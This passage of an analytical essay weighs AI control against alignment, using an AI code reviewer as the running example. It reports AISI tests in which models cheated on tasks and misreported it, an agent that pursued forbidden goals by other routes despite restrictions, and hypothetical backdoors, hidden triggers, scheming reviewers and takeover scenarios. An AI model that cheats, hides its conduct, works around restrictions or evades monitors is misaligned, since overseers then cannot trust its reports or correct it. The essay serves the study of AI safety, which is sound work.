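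A reader of the essay suggested in a comment that developers could give the model advantages in the test that it would not have in use, such as a private place to reason and full knowledge of the safeguards. If the model still failed to get past the safeguards, developers could be more confident in them. This would help, but it would be conclusive only if the tested model were at least as good as a real schemer in every respect. Even with full knowledge of the safeguards, the model might never try a strategy that a real schemer would use.

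A more direct reply, in another comment on the essay, is that alignment methods are even harder to evaluate than control methods. I find this convincing as a comparison.

To learn whether training has given the writer good aims, the company would have to know what the writer would do if it had a real chance to cause harm. The company would face the same difficulty in drawing out the writer's abilities, and would also have to work out whether the writer's good behaviour was sincere.

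But the reply shows only that control is easier to evaluate than alignment, and a developer might not be able to evaluate either well enough to depend on it. Another reason Leike prefers alignment is that he thinks it is unclear how well control will work on superhuman models. He regards alignment as the more lasting solution: "Don't try to imprison a monster, build something that you can actually trust!"

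### The controller's narrow job

When an AI reviewer is too capable to be trusted on the grounds that it is weak, defenders of control can still argue that its job is narrow. It has to report honestly on code, not behave well in every situation. The company can check that honesty by having it review code whose flaws the staff already know about.

This claim gives up some ground, since training the reviewer to be honest is a small amount of alignment work.

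Even a small amount of alignment may be hard to get. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests in which AISI ran five leading models 475 times each. All five cheated in some runs, by breaking a rule or taking a shortcut that the task did not allow. When AISI asked the narrow question of whether they had cheated, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

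The more capable models in these tests were no more likely to cheat than the others, and AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to how developers trained and aligned the models. So a company that picks a weaker reviewer may get one that doesn't scheme but still isn't honest. AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but if a reviewer fails to report a flaw, the flaw gets through whether or not the reviewer meant to hide it.

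The comparison with a reviewer is inexact because these models were reporting on their own conduct, while the reviewer reports on the writer's code and has no shortcut of its own to admit. The company can also measure how often the reviewer misses known flaws, and replace it if the rate is too high. But this measurement cannot cover flaws that the staff can neither make nor recognise.

### Some AIs, for a limited time

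Redwood Research does not claim that control will work for arbitrarily powerful AIs. It distinguishes three properties that an AI might have:

- It is very dangerous if it could cause an existential catastrophe when nobody takes countermeasures.
- It is transformatively useful if it could substantially reduce the risk from later AIs, probably by greatly speeding up research.
- It is uncontrollable if it is so good at evading safeguards, or at sabotaging tests of them, that controlling it is not feasible.

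Redwood Research expects AIs to become dangerous and useful before they become uncontrollable. To speed up research, an AI needs to make complicated plans, write software and understand its own situation, and those abilities are enough to make it dangerous. But it does not need to be vastly better than people at hacking or persuasion, the skills most likely to defeat safeguards. Vastly superhuman skill at the board game Go, by contrast, does not make an AI harder to control.

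An AI might still become superhuman at hacking as a by-product of training for something else. Redwood Research calls this a serious concern but thinks it unlikely, because such skills tend to rise with general ability unless developers train for them specifically, though it admits it is generalising from few cases. The software company has more reason to worry than most, since its writer specialises in code and hacking draws on much of the same knowledge.

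AIs may also become uncontrollable at a lower level of capability than Redwood Research hopes. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) notes that inability and control arguments both require the AI's abilities to stay below some threshold. A control argument assumes that the AI could not find a better attack than the red team did. According to the paper, this assumption becomes hard to justify once the AI is about as capable as human experts. Redwood Research would answer that its red team has more time, more information and AI assistance, so the AI would have to be considerably better than the experts before the assumption failed.

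Redwood Research also warns that a developer building more powerful AI as fast as possible might go from a transformatively useful AI to an uncontrollable one in less than a year. It therefore wants developers to delay uncontrollable AI, and argues that they would lose little by waiting. Suppose that people would need 30 years of research to replace all their earlier safety work with something better, and that setting up the safeguards takes three months. An AI that makes research 30 times faster would do the research in one year, for a total of 15 months. An AI that makes it 3,000 times faster would do the research in less than four days, but the safeguards would still take three months. The faster AI would save only about a year, and it might be far more dangerous.

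In 2024 Redwood Research thought this year might be available, because it expected the leading developers to be one to three years ahead of the others. But Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI models from human feedback, expects much faster gains in ability within a year or two, as AI automates AI research (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). AISI's leaders gave the British prime minister a similar warning in November 2026, Inc. Russia reports. They wrote that if AIs produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AIs, and errors missed at this stage could affect the next generation of models. They said they do not know when progress will speed up or by how much.

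If Christiano is right, the period in which control works could be short unless developers slow down on purpose. Whether a short period would be enough depends on what controlled AIs can contribute to aligning their successors, and Wentworth and Redwood Research's Buck Shlegeris disagree about this.

### Why an aligned AI should still be stoppable

*Position*, the May 2026 paper on stopping AI agents that are already running, argues that people will need control even for aligned agents, not just until alignment is ready. It uses "controllability" to mean an AI system's capacity to remain open to interruption, override, redirection and restriction while it runs, and to work normally when nobody is intervening. Alignment shapes what a system does by default, and controllability matters when that default turns out to be unsafe or people disagree about it.

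The paper tests this with 900 high-risk tasks, each with an explicit restriction. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 carried on despite the restriction in 63% of them. Two kinds of add-on safeguard reduced this only to 58% and 59%. In many cases the agent acknowledged the restriction, then pursued the forbidden goal by a different route.

These may have been failures of alignment, and a better-aligned agent might have stopped. The test cannot rule this out, because it did not include a perfectly aligned agent. But the argument doesn't depend on the test, because an aligned AI can still make an honest mistake, like the power-grid AI in Google DeepMind's example. A person who saw the mistake coming would want to be able to stop the AI.

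The distinction also depends on how the AI stops. Stopping because it accepts an instruction depends on the agent's own dispositions, which is close to alignment, whereas an agent is under control if it stops because someone has blocked a channel that all its actions must pass through. The paper proposes the second approach, using a layer between the agent and its tools that can block, pause or end what the agent is doing. It presents this as a goal for future systems and acknowledges that such a layer could make agents less useful and that people would have to settle who has the authority to use it.

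The software company could build a gate like this in front of its live systems and keep it even if the company came to trust both the writer and the reviewer. The gate could be a simple program, but someone or something would still have to decide when to close it.

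## The view that a controller can do without goals, or without intelligence

The argument that control presupposes alignment assumes that the controller of an advanced AI must be intelligent, and that an intelligent controller could have aims that conflict with its job. Some researchers deny the first assumption. They think a simple program can check the work of a far more capable AI if the AI has to present that work in a form the program can check. Others deny the second assumption, and want to build a highly intelligent AI that estimates how likely an action is to cause harm but has no goals of its own. If either group is right, the software company might be able to rely on its reviewer without aligning it.

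### Checking and finding

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds and no ingenuity. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Most computer scientists believe that finding such a proof can take vastly longer than checking it, but nobody has proved this.

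Multiplying 83 by 97 is just as conclusive whoever supplies the numbers, even if it is an AI trying to make the checker err. A checker of this kind therefore doesn't have to assess the AI's motives.

Software is harder to check because the company wants to know that a flaw is absent. Given an input that crashes a program, anyone can confirm the flaw by running the program. Showing that the program never crashes requires a proof that covers every input, because there are far too many to try them all. The company could require the writer to supply such a proof with each change and have a simple program check it, which computer scientists call proof-carrying code. The company would then refuse any change without a valid proof, and a scheming writer could not produce a valid proof of something false.

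### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 a simple checker vetted work that no human could follow. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The resulting proof is 17 million lines long. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he was releasing the argument before mastering the mathematics around it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human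 yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Specialists nevertheless certified the proof as correct within a day, because it is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes the language's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel is a short piece of code that applies the basic rules of logic. Given "A" and "if A then B", for example, it accepts "B", and it rejects any step the rules do not allow. Its checks do not depend on which steps are clever or what the theorem is for.

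Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains what the specialists had to establish. Besides running the proof through the checkers, they had to confirm that the code compiled and that the theorem it proved really was the Riemann hypothesis. For this they compared it, using two independent tools, with the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts in number theory had already vetted that statement, which is very short. In ordinary notation, it is:

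if *ζ*(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

So people had to understand this statement and the definitions it relies on, but not the 17 million lines that prove it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one program, con-leche, checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

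A checker can itself have faults. The release notes for Lean (2026) describe a kernel fault, fixed that July, that could have let through a false proof. The specialists therefore used several checkers written in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. The specialists also ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. This last precaution is control in the strict sense, because it would have worked whatever Claude was trying to do.

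The regress of verifiers that Yampolskiy described remains here, because someone still has to trust set theory, the computers, and the experts who read the definition. But the regress ends in things that are fixed and fairly small, and the programs among them have no plans of their own. Lean's kernel could not have come up with any of the mathematics, yet it was an adequate controller of an AI that could. If step 1 of the argument covers every kind of task, this is a clear counterexample to it.

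### Weak judges and strong debaters

Few of a company's questions about its AI come with a proof that a kernel can check. A checker can sometimes verify more by asking questions. Suppose a guest claims to taste a difference between two wines that the host cannot tell apart. The host tosses a coin to choose a bottle, pours a glass out of the guest's sight, and asks which bottle it came from. If the wines are identical, the guest can only guess, and the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is 1/2²⁰, or less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the host can be almost certain that the wines differ, despite being unable to taste the difference.

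This is an interactive proof. It works only if the guest cannot see the coin, and it shows that the wines differ, not which is better. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that this class is much larger than NP. But Shamir's method turns the question into algebra, so the question must have an exact mathematical form.

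AI debate is meant to provide similar power for questions that depend on human judgement. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose that two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a person, who decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. Training rewards the winner. They hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

An opponent can make an AI's claim easier to check. Suppose an AI claims that White can force a win from a certain chess position within 20 moves. A written proof would have to answer every possible defence, which could be too much for anyone to read. In a debate, the AI would play White and a second AI, which denies the claim, would play Black. If both play perfectly, White wins within 20 moves exactly when the claim is true. The judge only has to follow one game and recognise checkmate.

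Irving and his co-authors prove a general version of this. A judge who can do only quick checks can settle questions in NP by reading a single AI's proof, but can settle any question in PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. The theorem assumes that both debaters are trying to win and find the best moves, and that the judge is right about the small point on which the debate ends. Real debaters and judges may violate all of these assumptions, and experiments with AI judges have had mixed results.

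Later theoretical work has relaxed the first assumption. In the original version, the honest debater might need an impossibly large amount of computation to find its best moves. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents forms of debate in which the honest debater needs only a feasible amount, even if the dishonest debater has vastly more.

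The obfuscated arguments problem, as researchers call it, is harder. A dishonest debater might split a false claim into 1,000 smaller claims, one of which is wrong, with neither debater able to tell which one. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but not be able to find the error. If it challenges a claim at random, it will almost certainly pick a sound one and lose.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three authors, offers a partial solution. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and does not have to find the error. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute, and the debate continues on that claim. If the estimator gives each of 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true, and errors are independent, the whole argument has about a 37% chance of being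 sound (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A dishonest prover that doesn't know where its own error is can't show that any particular estimate is too low.

The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if the arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates do not change the conclusion. A correct argument with 1,000 essential steps would not be stable, because a small doubt about each step would be enough to overturn the conclusion. Many long mathematical proofs are like this, and they are better suited to Lean, a proof checker that verifies every step.

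If the software company used debate, a second AI would attack the writer's changes, and the staff would judge only the few lines of code on which the dispute ends. The staff could then be much less capable than they would otherwise need to be. But the guarantee depends on the second AI trying to win, so the company still needs to know something about the motives of an intelligent AI.

### A checker enforces only its specification

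Lean's kernel avoids that dependence because it has no motives, but it can check only what someone has stated exactly. The Riemann hypothesis was an ideal case because mathematicians had long agreed on what a proof had to establish.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project closer to the company's problem. Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to try to make it crash. It turned these tests into exact specifications and wrote proofs that the compiled code met them. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it could repair the code and prove the repaired version safe.

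These proofs are stronger than any test because they cover every input under 64 MB, but they are also narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they show only that the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. An image library that turned every picture upside down could therefore pass. The proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries, and they apply to a simplified model of the processor and operating system rather than to any physical machine.

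A program can contain the flaw that the company fears and still never crash. For example, a login page could accept each customer's password and also a secret password known only to the program's writer. The company could add a rule that only the customer's own password opens an account, but the writer might then put the flaw in the function that resets forgotten passwords. Each rule blocks a route that the company has already thought of, so the company is in the position of Carlsmith's museum defender, who has to block every possible theft in advance.

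One option is to specify everything a program should do, so that anything else counts as a violation. If a program sorts a list, its output must be in order and contain exactly the same items as the input. No hidden change to the output can satisfy both conditions. But a complete specification of all the software a business runs on might be nearly as long and complex as the software itself. The staff would have to write it, or have an AI write it and check that the AI had written what they meant.

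Anthropic's tests of bug-finding methods suggest how much depends on knowing the rule a program should follow. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), researchers had the model Claude Mythos 5 look for 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks such a rule. Using a method based on informal proofs, the model found eight of them from the source code alone and all 21 when the researchers also told it the rule. The totals may be too high, since several recent models remembered most of the older bugs from their training, but this would not easily explain why the rule made such a difference.

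Most of all, people would like to enforce a specification that an AI must cause no serious harm. To state this exactly, they would have to define harm and describe how a piece of code affects the world. Bostrom's term for writing down exactly what people care about is "direct specification", one of his methods for giving an AI good motives. So whoever writes the checker's rules still faces an alignment problem.

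The objection is strongest for AI whose work has open-ended effects, such as giving business advice or designing a medicine. It is weaker for limits on an AI's actions, such as "This program never sends data to another machine." That limit can be stated without referring to human values, and proving that a program obeys it would rule out many kinds of harm at once. A simple checker could therefore help to confine an AI even if nobody could specify what the AI should do within those limits.

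### What the undecidability result rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, put the specification problem aside. They suppose that people could state a perfectly reliable set of rules against harm in a programming language, and argue that strict containment would still be impossible. Their proof relies on a famous result of Alan Turing's, that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. The proof goes as follows:

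1. Suppose a program called Harm could always tell whether running any program on any input would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* stops, carries out an explicitly harmful action.
3. The new program harms people exactly when *T* stops.
4. So Harm could be used to tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

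This argument applies to a superintelligence if we assume it can run any program a computer can, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Then no algorithm can always give the right verdict.

The result leaves some cases decidable. As Alfonseca and colleagues point out, Turing's theorem does not rule out predicting whether many particular programs will stop. A program that prints the date and ends obviously does. They count a machine as containable only if the controller blocks it when it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. A more cautious controller could withhold a verdict on some programs and block everything it cannot prove safe. It could reject the program in step 2, which contains an explicit instruction to harm people, without solving Turing's problem. However, it would also block some harmless programs, perhaps including useful ones.

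Alfonseca and colleagues know that engineers use formal verification to prove properties of restricted kinds of program, for example in train scheduling. They think this cannot help with a superintelligence, because people would want to use a superintelligence on problems such as epidemics and climate change, which no restricted program could handle. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could verify everything a superintelligence might do. But a controller can check an AI's output instead of the AI. For example, if Claude wrote a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could check the proof without proving anything about Claude.

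The theorem applies to intelligent controllers too, since it covers every algorithm, however capable. It also gives no reason to prefer alignment to control, because a general test of whether a program will behave well faces the same limit. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero, which may be good enough for control.

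### Intelligence without aims

An intelligent controller could help where a simple checker does worst. Lean's kernel needs an exact rule, but a system that understood ordinary language could judge a change against a plain description of harm. In Anthropic's bug tests, Claude Mythos 5 worked out enough of the unstated rules to find 11 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code alone. But according to step 2 of the argument, a controller this able might have aims of its own.

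AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio thinks that an AI can be intelligent without having goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. Its world model would generate theories that could account for the available data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They suggest using it as a guardrail on AI agents, which are AIs that act to achieve goals. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and a simple rule would block the action if that probability were too high.

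The estimate has to reflect all the plausible theories, not just the most likely one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the writer submits a change containing an odd-looking function. There is a 95% chance that the function only makes the program faster, in which case the chance of serious harm is 0.1%. There is a 5% chance that it is a hidden way in, in which case the chance of harm is 90%. The overall probability of harm is

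0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 0.046

or about 4.6%. A company that blocks anything above 1% would block this change. A reviewer that settled on the likelier theory would report 0.1% and let it through.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an earlier paper by Bengio and other colleagues, explores a more cautious rule, which relies on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible given the data. In the example, this rule would put the chance of harm at 90%. The paper derives limits on how far the rule could underestimate the danger, assuming that the true theory is among those the system considers. This assumption is demanding when a more capable AI may have invented a new kind of attack.

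The engineer K. Eric Drexler had earlier questioned whether advanced AI must have broad aims. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task. Translation is his example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. A translation system may need to know a great deal about the world, but that knowledge does not give it broad aims. In Drexler's account, new services can come from other services that specialise in developing AI, so progress does not require a single self-improving AI, and agents are one kind of product among many.

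The company's reviewer would fit Drexler's scheme, since reading code and reporting flaws is a bounded task. Drexler argues that keeping a system to its task does not require formally specifying that task, and that AI could learn to predict what people would approve of. If so, an AI service could avoid much of the specification problem that limits proof checkers.

Drexler accepts that services are not safe by default, that they could make dangerous agents easier to build, and that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in a system of services. Companies have also moved towards agents, as Anthropic's use of them shows. Other designs may still be possible, as Drexler claims, but this trend suggests that the ready-made AIs a company can buy may not be the kind that he or Bengio would want as a controller.

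### Could a predictor acquire aims?

An accurate predictor may have a reason to influence the world if its answers affect what happens. Suppose people ask a widely trusted AI whether a bank will fail this month. If it answers that failure is 90% likely, customers withdraw their money and the bank probably fails. If it answers 1%, customers leave their money in and the bank survives. Either answer would look accurate afterwards. Training that rewards accuracy over many such questions could favour an AI that picks whichever answers make the world easier to predict, which would be something like an aim.

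Bengio and colleagues want to avoid this by keeping the AI's answers from affecting the data it trains on, and by asking what would happen if nobody acted on the answer. The company should likewise ask the reviewer how likely harm would be if the change took effect. If it asked whether the change *will* cause harm, the reviewer could make "no" the right answer by getting the change blocked.

A predictor might also acquire aims unrelated to its score. Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that training selects a system for how it behaves, and that a system may behave well in training to serve some other goal. For example, if a reviewer gave dishonest estimates only when a change contained a certain marker, and none of its ten million training examples contained that marker, it would score exactly the same as an honest reviewer.

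Bengio and colleagues can reply that, for a given set of data and starting assumptions, each question has only one correct probability, so an ideally trained predictor has no freedom to pursue anything else. This describes the system they are aiming for, but real training is finite and leaves many cases untested, so it may not produce that system.

Even so, a hidden aim must have a cause, and in today's models two plausible causes are training that rewards success at long tasks and the imitation of text by people who have goals. The Scientist AI's design leaves out that kind of training and tries to avoid imitation by treating what people write as evidence about the world, not as behaviour to copy. It therefore seems less likely than an agent to develop aims, though nobody has shown that the risk is negligible for a system as capable as the argument requires. People could also turn it into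 an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out the answer.

A company with such a reviewer would not have to give it good aims, but would need evidence that it had no aims that mattered. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of either. The company would, however, have a clearer standard to train towards, which is accurately estimating the chance that a change will open a path to its servers. The accuracy of that estimate does not depend on whose intentions the AI should serve, as the goodness of an aim does.

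## The view that controlled AI can be used to build trusted AI

Even if control of very advanced AI depends on aligned AI, people might not have to align a very advanced AI at the first attempt. They could use something they already trust to make or check a slightly more capable AI, then use that AI to make or check the next one. Researchers call this bootstrapping. It produces a trust chain that starts with people, in which trust in each AI is based on trust in the one before it.

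The software company's staff, for example, cannot tell whether a reviewer is honest if the reviewer understands code that they don't. But they may be able to tell whether a much simpler reviewer is honest, and that reviewer may help them judge a more capable one.

### Armstrong's chain of AIs

The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a chain like this in 2007. As Alignment Forum's *AGI Chaining* describes it, people first build an AI they can understand well enough to trust. That AI makes a more advanced one and verifies that it is trustworthy, and each new AI does the same for its successor. Each improvement has to be small enough for the creator to understand what it has made.

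Each link in this chain certifies only that the next link is trustworthy, so it does not have to know what a good future would look like. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong says that this reduces the hard problem of making an AI "friendly", or good for humanity, to "the somewhat easier problem of trust". People decide what a good future would look like with the AI at the top, which works out where a given moral system would lead and asks them whether they accept the result. Armstrong (2008), in *Chaining God*, argues that this suits human abilities, because people are often clueless about the consequences of a decision but good at judging those consequences once they see them. They still need the AI to describe the consequences honestly, and the chain is meant to ensure that it does.

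The design has rules for failure. If an AI in the chain says that it or another AI is untrustworthy, the chain gathers diagnostic information and people start again from scratch. They also start again if an AI passes its checks and then behaves badly. If the chain can stop people from shutting it down, they can only negotiate with it. Armstrong thinks that people are probably doomed if the chain breaks without anyone noticing.

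The restart rule deals only with failures that someone notices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new chain has a 60% chance of being sound, a 30% chance of failing visibly and a 10% chance of failing invisibly. People who restart after every visible failure will eventually get a chain with no visible failure. The chance that this chain has failed invisibly is 10/(60 + 10), or about 14%, which is higher than the original 10% because each restart is another opportunity for a hidden failure. The diagnostic information could improve these odds, but only if people can learn something about hidden failures from visible ones.

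Armstrong accepts that the method is slow. Every restart goes back to an AI simple enough for people to understand. If the chain keeps failing, or one of its AIs reports that the checks prevent further progress, people must either stop there or accept an AI they cannot trust. A company with competitors close behind would find it hard to stop.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano's design, iterated amplification, is meant to make each AI trustworthy through the way it is trained. He described it with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person breaks a question that is too hard to answer directly into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current AI, and combines the answers. Developers then train the AI to produce the combined answer by itself, and the person uses the improved AI to help with still harder questions.

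In one of the paper's test problems, the AI must work out where an item ends up after someone applies the same shuffle many times. To find its position after 64 shuffles, it is enough to ask where it is after 32, and then where an item in that position goes after 32 more. An AI that can handle one shuffle can therefore learn to handle two, then four, and, after six rounds of doubling, 64. In the experiments, a simple program stood in for the person, and the AI learned this and four similar tasks without seeing correct answers to the hard questions.

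Each stage in this design produces the examples from which the next AI learns. It ensures that each example came from a process that a person directed, but it does not inspect the next AI itself. If the copies of the AI are honest and the person combines their answers sensibly, an AI that imitates the person and copies working together should be honest too.

However, the AI might learn something other than faithful imitation, and the basic procedure has no alarm or restart rule to catch this. A mistake in one round becomes training data for the next, and models can also pass on hidden traits through the data they produce.

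Joshua Clymer, lead author of *Safety Cases*, uses a version of the scheme in a discussion of his essay *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025). Developers train an AI to simulate a particular researcher working for three months. Many copies of this AI then work together to produce what the researcher would have produced in six months, and they check an AI that simulates six months of work directly. The simulated period doubles at each step until it reaches decades.

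A commenter objected that some work cannot be split this way, because each step depends on everything learned in earlier steps, and brief notes passed from one copy to the next would lose too much. The commenter added that a system made of safe parts is not necessarily safe, and that the research organisation Ought had tried roughly this years ago without success. The company's reviewer could have the same difficulty if the writer spreads a flaw over several changes and each copy of the reviewer sees only one of them. Every copy can then truthfully report that its own change looks harmless.

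Clymer conceded that the scheme is probably far from the best. He chose it because it is easy to discuss, and he expects AI agents to eventually find better ways of making their successors safe.

### From controlled AI to AI that people defer to

Carlsmith's plan can begin with AIs that nobody trusts. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs are too weak to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures people take, but able enough to make people much better at dealing with AI. Developers would restrain these AIs with option control and have them do alignment research, then use that research to give the next generation of AIs better motives.

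At this stage, people and any models they trust check the work of the AI doing the research, and that AI does not certify anything itself. If it misbehaves, the restrictions are supposed to hold while people replace it.

Carlsmith wants option control to have this role, and writes that reliance on it "should be temporary". Rewards for cooperating are also a form of option control, and they too become less effective as an AI becomes more capable, because it may be able to take the reward for itself.

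Clymer's essay is about the point where control gives way to trust. He says developers have "passed the buck" once AI agents do most of the company's AI research and human oversight has little effect on safety. Developers could pass this point without deciding to. He imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, about 20 years of full-time human work, so a person who still had to approve the results could only rubber-stamp them.

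At this point, he asks only that the agents be more capable at the work than the people they replace, and at least as trustworthy. This standard is easier to meet than absolute safety, since people also make mistakes and leak secrets. But meeting it could still leave a great deal of danger if the human researchers were not going to make AI safe either.

One commenter compared the plan to having people with an IQ of 60 control people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to the people running a government. Clymer agreed that control would fail over such a chain, but argued that trust could be passed along it. In his example, an AI restricts its successor while testing it on short tasks, then has to trust that successor to create the next AI. The people at the start cannot restrict the final AI, but they can rely on it if every AI along the way was honest and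 judged its successor correctly.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from February 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about full deference, in which AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, handle dangers from outside the company and make the strategic decisions. Restrictions are not enough for this, because people cannot check whether an AI has chosen a good overall strategy for dealing with AI risk. An AI that people defer to must not be scheming, and it must also do good work when nobody can judge the quality of that work.

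Redwood Research treats deference as a matter of degree. A company might let an AI run some kinds of safety research on its own while people still make the strategic decisions.

Proponents hope that early AIs need only be good enough to improve on themselves. Redwood Research describes such AIs as being in the "Basin of Good Deference", meaning that they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make sure their successors are more so. Clymer compares this to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push but leaves the bowl after a hard one.

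A simple model shows what this requires. Let *d* be the distance between an AI's aims and the intended ones. Suppose that each AI corrects a fraction *r* of the distance it inherits when it makes a successor, and that the step to a more capable AI adds a new error *s*. The successor's distance is then

(1 − *r*)*d* + *s*

If *s* is 2 and the AIs correct nothing, the distance reaches 40 after 20 generations. If they correct half of it each generation, a distance that starts below 4 never exceeds 4. But an AI with worse aims may also be less likely to notice or want to correct them. In that case *r* falls as *d* grows, and beyond some distance each generation is worse than the last. The plan depends on starting well inside that limit, and nobody knows where it is. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it may be very hard to reach.

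Correction also takes time, and rivals may advance during it. Redwood Research estimates that, given a good start, AIs would have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month. It also says that a rushed handover would be hugely risky and that more time beforehand would be far better.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a 2026 summary of a plan by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, arranges these ideas into a sequence of steps. The plan is for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company controls its AIs while they help with safety research. It stops making them more capable once they are just capable enough to take over that research completely. It then spends most of its remaining lead making them trustworthy before handing the research over to them.

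The roadmap distinguishes the minimum capability for a handover from the maximum capability at which control still works. If AIs reach the minimum for a handover first, the company can do all its preparation under control. If control fails first, the company has to stop earlier or risk continuing with AIs it can neither control nor trust. Requiring AIs to be ready for a handover before control fails is a stricter condition than the one in Redwood Research's original case for control. That case required only that AIs become very useful before they become uncontrollable, and an AI can speed up research enormously while still being unfit to run it.

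Greenblatt and Larsen write that, with so little time, the most likely outcome of their plan is arguably that misaligned AI takes over. They expect real companies to do worse, by increasing capability too quickly and then letting AIs take over by default as people fall behind. If an AI turns out to be scheming after the handover, people may no longer be able to follow Armstrong's rule of starting again. Redwood Research says that people would have a better chance of recovering if they had deferred to a weaker schemer, but does not consider this a promising hope.

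### Where the first trusted link could come from

Each AI in Armstrong's chain is approved by the one before it. A dishonest AI at the start could approve a dishonest successor, and every later approval would then be worthless, however long the chain. In iterated amplification, the person who divides up the questions has to do it well, since the AI learns from the result. Carlsmith's plan can use untrusted AIs for a while, but somebody trustworthy has to judge their research, and the first AI to take over has to be honest.

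All three designs begin with people, who are the obvious candidates. People can judge a simple AI, but they are slow and too few. Carlsmith points out that if people check only a sample of an AI's actions, and the AI can do serious harm in a few actions, there is a substantial chance that nobody checks any of those few.

Models too weak to scheme are faster and cheaper. But people trust such a model because of what it cannot do, and that reason doesn't extend to a more capable successor. At some point in the chain, people have to trust an AI because it doesn't want to deceive them, not because it can't. A trust chain divides the alignment problem into smaller steps, but at least one is still an alignment problem. How large that step can be depends on how much weaker a judge can be than the AI it judges and still judge it reliably.

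The first link could also be a team of weaker or specialised AIs, as Carlsmith suggests, or Bengio's Scientist AI, if it really had no aims. A proof checker could certify any part of the work that has an exact specification.

The company might also try to get honest reviews from AIs it does not trust, for example by planting flaws and making sure the AIs report them. Carlsmith thinks this could help with weaker AIs, but he calls it "an extremely dicey game" with a superintelligence because of the risk of collusion.

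Greenblatt and Larsen instead consider having developers use AI to help create whole brain emulations, which are working copies of human brains on computers. These could think at AI speed without people having to trust an AI's judgement. They very tentatively guess that this would take three to five years of massive effort after AIs become powerful, which would make it almost hopeless for a company with a lead of a few months.

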